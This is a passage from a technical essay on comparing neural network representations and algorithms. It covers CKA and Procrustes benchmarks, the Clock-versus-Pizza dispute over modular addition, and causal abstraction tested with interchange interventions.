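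Only the correlation version of soft matching respects the two ReLU symmetries and also separates D from A. It first centres each neuron's activations and divides them by their length, which removes C's factor of 2. D scores low because both of its units rise with x, so neither matches A's unit ReLU(−x) well. But the normalization also makes a nearly silent neuron count as much as a very active one, so the measure discards the information about scale that Kornblith and colleagues wanted to keep.

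It also doesn't handle split neurons. If we split A's first unit into two identical units, two thirds of the new layer's weight falls on ReLU(x), compared with half in A. A sixth of the weight then has to move between mismatched neurons, and the score drops to about 0.70. Duplicating both units would leave the score at 1. Matching each neuron to its most similar partner gives the split network a perfect score, but that method also gave X and Y perfect scores against Z, even though X and Y had nothing in common.

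## Testing measures where the right answer is known

Measures with the same invariances can still rank networks differently, as CKA and the angle after the best rotation did with C and D. To choose between measures, we need cases where we already know the right answer. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) uses the networks' behaviour to determine that answer. They want a measure to have *sensitivity*, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specificity*, ignoring changes that don't.

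They mainly compared linear CKA, PWCCA and the orthogonal Procrustes distance. PWCCA is a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to the directions that account for more of a layer's activations. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains between two representations after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

### Random seeds and deleted components

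To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. They expected each layer to be close to the same layer in the other model. But under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did better, since under CKA the other model's layer 7 was closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same model. Procrustes made this distinction only for layers four or five apart.

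To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to judge the sentiment of film reviews from what was left. A measure detected the deletion once the distance it gave between the damaged and intact layers exceeded the distance it usually gave between two networks trained from different random seeds. These are the results for BERT's last layer, where the probe had 80% accuracy before any deletion and guessing gives 50%.

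| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA does badly because it squares the variances of the components, so the largest ones dominate the score. Suppose a layer has one component with variance 100 and fifty with variance 1. Deleting the fifty removes a third of the total variance, but the CKA between the old layer and the new one is √(100² / (100² + 50)), or about 0.998. The squared Procrustes distance is about 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 2 for normalized representations. CCA has the opposite weakness, because noise in a tiny component can count as much as a change in a large one.

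Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a score. They took the best-performing representation in a collection as the reference and checked whether representations further from it, according to the measure being tested, also differed more from it in performance. The score is the rank correlation between distance and performance difference, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

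| What varied between the language models | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-matching shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
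| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes had the best average (0.580), slightly ahead of CKA (0.557) and PWCCA (0.544). On image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA were about equal. The main argument for Procrustes is that it never did badly where another measure did well.

The third row complicates specificity, because models that differ only in their seed can behave differently. It compares 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary sentences alone. A measure that ignored the seed completely would have missed them. No measure did well in the last two rows, which Ding and colleagues offer as a challenge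 for future measures.

### Moving CKA without changing the function

CKA can also change a great deal when a network's function doesn't change at all. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a layer in which some inputs' activations all move by the same distance in the same direction. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, nothing downstream changes. Davari and colleagues proved that as the distance grows, the CKA between the original layer and the altered one approaches

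ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/v · √d.

Here the original activations have mean zero, ρ is the share of inputs in the smaller of the two groups (moved and unmoved), and m is that group's mean activation. v is the average squared length of an activation vector, and d estimates how many directions the activations effectively use.

If only one of 10,000 activations moves, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0001. If that activation had a typical length and d = 25, CKA falls towards 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 activations are unchanged.

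Network A shows the same effect on a small scale. If we add a third hidden unit that computes c·ReLU(x − 1) and has an outgoing weight of zero, the network still computes |x| in the same way. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the new unit responds only to 2, and as c grows, the CKA with the original layer falls towards 0.56. By comparison, D scores 0.993 against A.

Davari and colleagues tested the theorem on an image classifier. They shifted the activations of one class in a direction that kept it separable from the others. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly zero, although the same linear classifier could still classify both with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but only when the shift was very large.

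Davari and colleagues also retrained a classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make all the layers look alike, or all look different, and accuracy dropped only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They could also make the chart of CKA scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. This is weaker evidence against CKA than the theorem is, because retraining changes a network's internals, so the changed scores may be correct. But they found that the retraining had raised the scores by moving a group of images from one class away from the rest, much as in the theorem. They add that some of these changes may not arise in many applications, and recommend using several measures together.

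Stitching experiments also show that CKA can differ from functional similarity. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that a map could join two networks successfully even when CKA dropped markedly. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA and stitching could also differ significantly on inputs that the first network represents in the same way as ordinary test images.

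### Similarity that comes from the inputs

CKA can also be too high. It compares which inputs two layers represent as alike, and two pictures with similar pixels will often have similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different noise to the parameters of a trained image classifier. The CKA between the random networks' first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained classifier and a version fine-tuned on other images, although the second pair should have had much more in common.

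Cui and colleagues correct for this by regression. They compute a similarity matrix for the raw inputs, find the multiple of it that best predicts each layer's similarity matrix, subtract that multiple from the layer's matrix, and compare what is left. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The corrected measure distinguishes the pairs better and still ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

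To measure the improvement, they trained 50 classifiers on small images, compared each with a classifier trained on a larger collection, and counted how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified every pair, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, both versions identified almost no pairs. Networks trained on different images may well have little in common in their later layers, so this may not be a fault of the measures.

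### The ReSi benchmark

These tests each covered only a few measures and kinds of network. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) compared 24 measures on 14 architectures that process images, text or graphs. They defined the right answer in two ways. In *grounding by prediction*, which follows Ding and colleagues, networks whose outputs differ more should also have representations that differ more. In *grounding by design*, they trained each group of networks differently, and a measure should score networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups.

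Two of the six tests use prediction, one based on differences in accuracy and the other on differences in individual outputs. Three use groups of networks that differ in how many training labels are random, how strongly the training data have been altered, or how reliable a shortcut is. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network get lower similarity scores.

The shortcut test comes closest to testing whether two networks use the same method. Klabunde and colleagues added a feature to the training inputs that matched the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance. When the feature is reliable, a network can use it as a shortcut instead of using the real content. The table gives results for one network and data set of each kind, and 1 is a perfect score.

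| Measure | Shortcut: graphs | Shortcut: text | Shortcut: images | Layer order: graphs | Layer order: text | Layer order: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

Jaccard similarity compares which inputs are nearest neighbours in the two layers. For this text model, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on the shortcut test, so even the best often failed to distinguish networks that relied on different features.

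No measure did best on every kind of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers use, ranked first for images. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit the task.

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether a measure should ignore isotropic scaling, the invariance that Kornblith and colleagues justified least. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale both representations to the same overall size. In the text example, the version that kept the original sizes was much better at detecting how many training labels had been random (0.86 against 0.49). In the graph example, it was much worse at tracking differences in outputs (−0.18 against 0.63). Keeping overall size therefore helps reveal some differences between networks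 but obscures others.

All of these results except those from the layer-order test come from the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in grounding by design. They checked that the groups behaved as intended, but two networks that behave identically can still work differently inside. A measure that correctly separated two such networks within a group would be scored lower for it.

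### When function determines representation

Grounding by prediction assumes that representation tracks function. Braun and colleagues examined that assumption in two-layer linear networks, where they could write down every solution to a task. They found solutions with almost arbitrary hidden representations, such as the elephant, and checked how common measures behave when a network drifts at random from one perfect solution to another.

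One of these measures, the correlation between two networks' similarity matrices, fluctuated unpredictably when the networks could drift freely, whether or not they computed the same function. It stayed constant when Braun and colleagues allowed only solutions with the smallest possible weights.

They also tried to predict one hidden layer from another by linear regression. Predictions were only slightly better on average between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. How well a layer predicted others depended more on whether it held information about the input that the task didn't need. A layer with such information could predict many other layers well, including layers from networks with a different function. A high score was therefore poor evidence that two networks did the same thing.

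Networks that compute the same function also have matching representations if they are as robust as possible to noise in their parameters. The hidden activations multiply noise in the second layer's weights, so larger activations increase the error. The second layer's weights multiply noise from the first layer, so larger second-layer weights also increase the error. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra error therefore grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², where H contains the hidden activations and W₂ the second layer's weights. Encoding information the task doesn't need makes H larger without improving performance. Braun and colleagues proved that all solutions that minimize this sum have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data.

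Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data don't have this effect. Both depend only on the product W₂W₁, and a network can carry surplus information in its hidden layer without changing that product.

Braun and colleagues similarly took a ReLU network trained to recognize handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set. They also made networks that computed exactly the same function as the original by rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding disconnected ones. With noise in the parameters, these networks got worse faster than the original.

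Noise robustness may help explain why trained networks often have similar representations, but it can't define sameness, because it isn't invariant to rescaling. If we add a little noise of the same size to every weight of A and C, C's expected squared error on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 is about 1.6 times A's.

### Nearly equal outputs

For the last layer of many networks, there is a more encouraging theorem. A classifier or language model typically turns an input x into a vector f(x), has a vector g(y) for every possible label or next token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any fixed label y₀,

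log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If the f vectors have M dimensions and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) span all of them, we can choose M labels and solve these equations for f(x). A second network with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so its f must be a linear transformation of the first network's. The transformation is invertible if both networks use all M dimensions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that language models easily have enough tokens for this. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

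This is compatible with the elephant example, because the hidden layers in Braun's networks can have more dimensions than the outputs depend on, so we can't infer everything in them from the outputs.

Trained networks don't have exactly equal outputs, however, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar internal representations. They compared outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In their construction, each label has a cluster of inputs around it, and the second network arranges the clusters in a different order, but both networks usually favour the same label. Making the g vectors longer makes both networks more confident, which brings the divergence towards zero without moving the f vectors.

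In a simulation, lengthening the g vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the two networks' f vectors never rose above 0.001. To see how this can happen, suppose two networks are both almost certain that a picture shows a cat, but one gives most of the tiny remaining probability to "dog" and the other to "spaceship". This difference adds very little to the divergence, but the logarithms of those tiny probabilities can be very different, and so can the representations.

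Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in practice. They trained two image classifiers with two-dimensional f vectors and got almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18). In one classifier, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so this isn't a real instance of the theorem. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also probably makes such rearrangements more common than usual.

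They also defined a stricter distance between output distributions, based on how log-probabilities vary, so that unlikely labels matter too. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last-layer representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions, after each network's vectors have been put in comparable coordinates. The bound is uninformative once it reaches 1, so ε has to be below 0.25 for two dimensions and below 0.0005 for a thousand. The distance between the two image classifiers was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative. On a simpler artificial task, wider networks had closer outputs by this distance and more similar representations, which suggests that larger models may agree more than the theorem guarantees. Researchers don't yet have a comparable theorem for earlier layers.

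### The dispute over behavioural tests

Klabunde and colleagues point out in their survey that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. Networks that behave alike may still have different representations. Behaviour can therefore show that a measure missed a difference, but not that it was wrong to report one.

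Rank correlation with behaviour ignores this asymmetry. The difference in performance would get the best possible score as a measure, even though it involves no internals. Ding and colleagues consider using this measure but decide against it because a small set of tasks could miss differences between representations. They also don't expect any measure to correlate perfectly with a single task, and look for one that correlates fairly well with many.

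This defence is reasonable when the differences would eventually appear in behaviour, as they did in the fine-tuned BERT models. But the three-unit network from the opening example uses D's method to compute |x| for every input, so no behavioural test could favour a measure for separating it from A. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, its CKA with A is 0.962, while C, which is A with one neuron rescaled, scores 0.966. CKA treats a harmless rescaling and a different method as almost equally large changes, and a behavioural benchmark could not show which score is wrong.

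Researchers can get around this problem by building pairs of networks whose relation is known. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies nine standard measures to two networks that compute exactly the same function, one made from the other by reordering and rescaling individual neurons. Such pairs can only test specificity. To test discrimination, researchers need pairs that produce the same outputs by methods known to differ, which they can get by building the networks by hand.

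## Modular addition: one algorithm or two?

Networks trained to add numbers modulo p seemed to supply pairs with the same outputs and different methods, without anyone having to build them by hand. Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 11 + 3 = 2 modulo 12, as on a clock. Small networks learn the task perfectly, and researchers have worked out many of their internal steps. (They have also used the task to follow networks through training, for example with a measure called tensor similarity.)

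*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) concludes that networks trained on modular addition learn at least two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that they all share one. The dispute is partly about what happens inside the networks and partly about how much detail a comparison should include.

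### One sum, two procedures

Both procedures start by placing the numbers 0 to p − 1 evenly around a circle, with the number a at the angle θₐ = 360° × ka/p from the horizontal axis. The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 11 is at 330 degrees, with coordinates (0.866, −0.5), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

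**The Clock** adds the two angles by means of the identities

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b.

For 11 + 3 this gives (0.5, 0.866), the point at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score, or logit, equal to the dot product of this point and c's position. The score is cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), so the answer 2 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.866.

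The identities require the network to multiply one input by another. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

**The Pizza** averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 11 and 3 is (0.433, 0.25), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 30 degrees. In general, the midpoint is cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) times the point at angle (θₐ + θ_b)/2. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, which is 60 degrees here.

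Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. In one version that Zhong and colleagues describe, a midpoint (x, y) becomes

(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2).

For our sum this is (0.183, 0.354), which points to about 63 degrees. The scores are 0.398 for 2, 0.354 for 3 and 0.335 for 1, so the correct answer, 2, has the highest score. A ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values, as network A does in the opening example.

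Unlike the Clock, the Pizza gives different scores to pairs with the same sum. Every score is proportional to |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre. For example, 1 + 1 and 11 + 3 both give 2, but the midpoint of 1 and 1 is twice as far from the centre, so all its scores are twice as high. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza gives 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 the same scores, all zero. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get weak scores. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

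### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, so it could only add the two numbers' vectors before its hidden layer. Model B had ordinary attention. They compared the two models using two measures.

*Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine between a logit's gradients with respect to the vectors for a and b, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. The Pizza adds the two vectors before doing anything else, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, and the measure is 1. For an ideal Clock, the cosine is cos(θₐ − θ_b), which averages to zero over all pairs.

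*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logit of the correct answer. It groups the input pairs (a, b) by a − b, takes the average standard deviation within the groups, and divides it by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 when a − b alone determines the logit, as in a Pizza with no noise. Zhong and colleagues typically saw values below 0.4 for Pizzas and above that for Clocks.

| | Model A | Model B |
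|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

With the models' input vectors reduced to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected if nearly opposite pairs fail. With three circles, Model A got 91.4% of sums right and Model B got 100%.

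This is strong evidence that the two models differ and that Model A is a Pizza. The evidence that Model B is a Clock is weaker, because its gradient symmetricity is 0.33, well above the zero of an ideal Clock.

Both measures also depend only on how the logits respond to the two input vectors, so they can't distinguish two networks that have the same response but different hidden layers. Zhong and colleagues chose this deliberately. They define the Pizza by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit because the factor |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| can arise in many ways.

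### How architecture shifts the outcome

Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate to see when each procedure appears. The rate sets the mix between constant attention (0) and ordinary attention (1). At a width of 128, networks with a low rate were mostly Pizzas and those with a high rate were mostly Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. At a width of 1,024, after several tries, they found a Pizza with fully ordinary attention. They suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention.

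The two procedures don't cover every network. Some networks may use the Clock on one circle and the Pizza on another. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%.

### The case for one shared algorithm

McCracken and colleagues base the shared algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace a large modular sum with several smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, and 3 and 4 have no common factor, every number from 0 to 11 has a different combination of remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, to add 11 and 3 modulo 12, we can find the sum's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4, which are both 2. The numbers from 0 to 11 with remainder 2 modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 modulo 4 are 2, 6 and 10. These lists, called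 cosets, have only 2 in common, so the answer is 2.

A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets. For example, a neuron with frequency 17 responds almost equally to numbers that are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than twice 59. If it responds most strongly to 0, it also responds strongly to 7, 14, 52 and 45. Each frequency supports a different cluster of answers, and the network outputs the answer with the strongest combined support.

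They tested this on networks without attention and on both of Zhong's types of transformer, with one to four layers:

- In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with such waves didn't reduce accuracy. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.
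- The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This fits their theorem that about that many random frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.
- With a modulus of 66, which does have smaller factors, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

This is consistent with the claim that Clock and Pizza circuits differ. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two circuits can be very different, and compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

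The evidence for waves is convincing, but the shared algorithm is so general that it rules out little. The proof that neurons respond to approximate cosets applies to any neuron that responds as a wave, so an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza both count as using the shared algorithm. A network that memorized all 3,481 sums would not, but nobody in this dispute thinks the networks memorize the sums.

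### Whether trained networks contain a Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur in practice. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at each group's inputs to the ReLU. An ideal Clock would place all pairs of inputs on a circle, with one point for each sum, while a Pizza would spread their midpoints over a disc. In two models released by Zhong and colleagues, one of each type, the points formed a disc, and two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance.

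They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were only 0.03 apart. Each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for a third design, which receives the two vectors side by side instead of adding them.

This is good evidence that Zhong's Clock network isn't a pure Clock, and its gradient symmetricity is consistent with that. However, two networks with the same disc may still use it differently, just as network A's hidden layer can be used to compute either |x| or x.

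Model B's output also suggests that it uses more than the disc. On a disc, each neuron's input is proportional to cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2). Without biases, ReLU passes the size of this factor on to the output, so a network that used only the disc would have the Pizza's dependence on a − b. Model B mostly lacks that dependence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond directly to a + b, which requires multiplication. The residual stream could also carry products past the hidden layer to the output. These contributions might affect the output a lot even if they account for little of the variance, just as deleting small components from BERT had a large effect on its output.

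Zhong's measures still separate the two designs to some extent. For gradient symmetricity, the distance between them was 0.78, compared with 1.35 between the constant-attention and side-by-side designs. A distance of 0.78 is hard to reconcile with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' conclusion that the two designs are very close under all metrics, but they are right that the results overlap and that neither measure classifies every network correctly.

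They also argue that even the side-by-side networks belong with the others. Those networks form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps both angles, and a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection can't be undone, because it sends different points on the torus to the same point on the disc. On a clock face, for example, it sends both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 to the centre. "The same up to a projection" is therefore not symmetric, so it can't be an equivalence relation.

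Work from 2026 hasn't settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both Zhong's result that several algorithms exist and McCracken's unification of them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network for this task as running the Clock. In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (2026), McCracken's group extends its approach to a related family of tasks and again reports a version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

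### Stating the level of detail

People could agree about what these networks compute and still disagree about whether the algorithms are the same. The table compares the ideal procedures and the two trained models at several levels of detail.

| What one compares | Ideal Clock and Pizza, p = 59 | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The answer chosen | same | same |
| The logits | different | different |
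| First-layer inputs, up to a linear map | different | nearly the same |
| The use of several frequencies to single out an answer | same | same |

We can't use the invariances discussed so far to choose between these rows. They cover changes such as reordering neurons or rotating a layer, none of which turns an ideal Clock into a Pizza. A definition that ignores all these changes could still compare only the networks' answers, or only their first layers.

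A definition therefore has to state its level of detail: which quantities must match, at which points in the computation, and how closely. Claiming only that two networks "learned the same algorithm" doesn't meet this requirement. The requirement leaves the choice of level open, so a definition must also meet the discrimination requirement. Anyone who proposes a level should be able to name a network that solves the task but counts as different.

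*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs three networks for modular addition, one from cosine waves, one from square waves and one from a mixture, and proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as their hidden layers grow. The facts about these networks aren't in dispute. Their individual weights differ, but one could reasonably say that they share a method built on waves.

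### Why no single relation may exist

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue, more radically, that no equivalence relation on ordinary programs captures "the same algorithm". One of their reasons is that the level at which programs are described can decide the question in advance. Euclid's algorithm, for example, has a version that uses division and one that uses subtraction. On a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, with each number written as a row of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program. Blass and colleagues therefore insist on a language that can express the two versions separately.

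Their most serious objection remains even if we fix one person and one purpose, because small changes can add up, as they did with the tree programs. In another of their examples, a teacher divides 64 exam papers into equal stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merges the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if there are 64 stacks of one paper, and insertion sort if there is one stack of 64. These are different algorithms by almost anyone's standards, since insertion sort can need 2,016 comparisons and mergesort never needs more than 321. But doubling the size of the stacks seems a mere detail, and six doublings turn mergesort into insertion sort.

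The same thing can happen with the Clock and the Pizza. Consider a network whose logits are

(1 − t + t·|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|) · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

At t = 0 this formula is the Clock's, and at t = 1 it is the Pizza's. For odd p, every value of t in between gives the right answer, and a small enough step in t hardly changes any logit. If each small step leaves the algorithm the same, then by transitivity the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm.

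We could settle for a definition relative to a purpose or a level instead of an all-purpose relation, and Blass and colleagues agree that sameness depends on purpose. But stating a purpose doesn't remove the chain of sorting programs, since each step along it can still seem too small to matter for that purpose.

Stating a level precisely does remove it. Blass and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if they have the same states, the same initial states and the same rule for getting from one state to the next. This relation is transitive because it requires the listed features to be exactly equal. We can choose the level by choosing what to include in the state. The programs that look up six or 63 values in a binary tree are equivalent if each does all its work in one step and the state doesn't record the look-ups, but not if the state does record them.

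Other definitions list different features. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) extends this approach to programs that exchange information with their surroundings, and requires the programs to behave alike in all possible situations. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) compares records of the steps programs take as they run. Some work on neural networks likewise defines an algorithm relative to a chosen abstraction.

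Exact equality is harder to use with trained networks, because their activations almost never match exactly. Allowing a tolerance between pairs of networks brings the chains back. We can avoid the chains by classifying each network on its own, for example as a Pizza if its distance irrelevance is below 0.4. This gives an equivalence relation, but it separates a network at 0.39 from one at 0.41 and groups the one at 0.41 with one at 0.99.

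## Agreement under intervention

Two networks can have the same activations and use them differently, which is why the shared disc in the modular-addition networks didn't settle whether they use the same algorithm. Researchers can find out how a network uses an internal value by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. This suggests that two systems should count as doing the same thing internally only if they also respond alike when corresponding internal values change.

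### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the requirement precise by comparing a network with a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a definition that we can break into four steps:

1. *The low-level network.* Treat each unit as a variable with a mechanism that computes it from earlier variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a fixed value.
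2. *The high-level algorithm.* Describe the proposed method in the same way, with far fewer variables.
3. *The alignment map.* Give each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, and a rule that translates the group's activations into values of the variable. Some units may belong to no group.
4. *The condition.* Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then performing it on the algorithm.

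The condition is τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i, where Nᵢ is the network after the intervention, τ translates the network's states into states of the algorithm A, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on A. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the resulting description of the network as lossy but accurate, because it merges many small variables into a few large ones without misdescribing how they affect one another.

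Researchers mostly test the condition with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, record some of its activations, and insert them while the network runs on a different input, the base. Every inserted value is therefore one the network produces on some real input.

### An interchange intervention on (a and b) or c

Suppose the task is to compute (a and b) or c from three bits. The *and-then-or* algorithm first computes m = (a and b), and then answers 1 if m or c is 1. Two small networks give the right answer on all eight inputs:

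- E has the hidden units ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(c), and answers 1 if their sum is above ½.
- F has the hidden units ReLU(1 − a − c) and ReLU(1 − b − c), and answers 1 if their sum is below ½.

E's first unit is 1 exactly when a and b are both 1, so we can match it to m. F's first unit is 1 only when a and c are both 0, and its second only when b and c are both 0. F therefore computes (a or c) and (b or c), which always equals (a and b) or c.

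Suppose the base input is 000 and the source is 110. In the algorithm, m is 1 on the source, and setting m to 1 while c stays at 0 changes the answer from 0 to 1. E's first unit is also 1 on the source. Inserting that value into the base run raises the sum to 1, so E's answer also changes to 1. F's first unit is 0 on the source. Inserting that value leaves F's second unit at 1, so F's answer stays 0.

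| Base | Source | Algorithm, m from the source | E, first unit from the source | F, first unit from the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

E agrees with the algorithm on all 64 pairs of base and source, and F agrees on 44. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of examples on which the two levels agree, so E scores 100% and F scores 69%. As a baseline, F agrees with the algorithm on 52 of the 64 pairs, or 81%, when we insert nothing into it, because many interventions don't change the right answer.

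No alignment map can make F's hidden layer implement and-then-or. Both of F's hidden units are 0 on the input 110 and also on 001. If we replace m with its value on the source 000, the algorithm's answer changes to 0 for the base 110 but stays at 1 for the base 001. F's hidden layer is the same for both bases, and we insert the same values into it, so F has to give the same answer for both. A similar argument shows that E doesn't implement F's method. The requirement therefore distinguishes E from F, even though they give the same output on every input.

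We can compare networks by fixing an algorithm and asking which of them implement it. We have to fix the algorithm rather than ask whether they share one, because every network that solves a task implements the algorithm that goes from input to answer in a single step. Choosing the algorithm's variables is another way of stating the level of detail of the comparison.

Reordering or rescaling the units doesn't affect the verdict as long as the alignment map can change to match. If we double the incoming weights and bias of E's first unit and halve its outgoing weight, an activation of 2 now means that m is 1.

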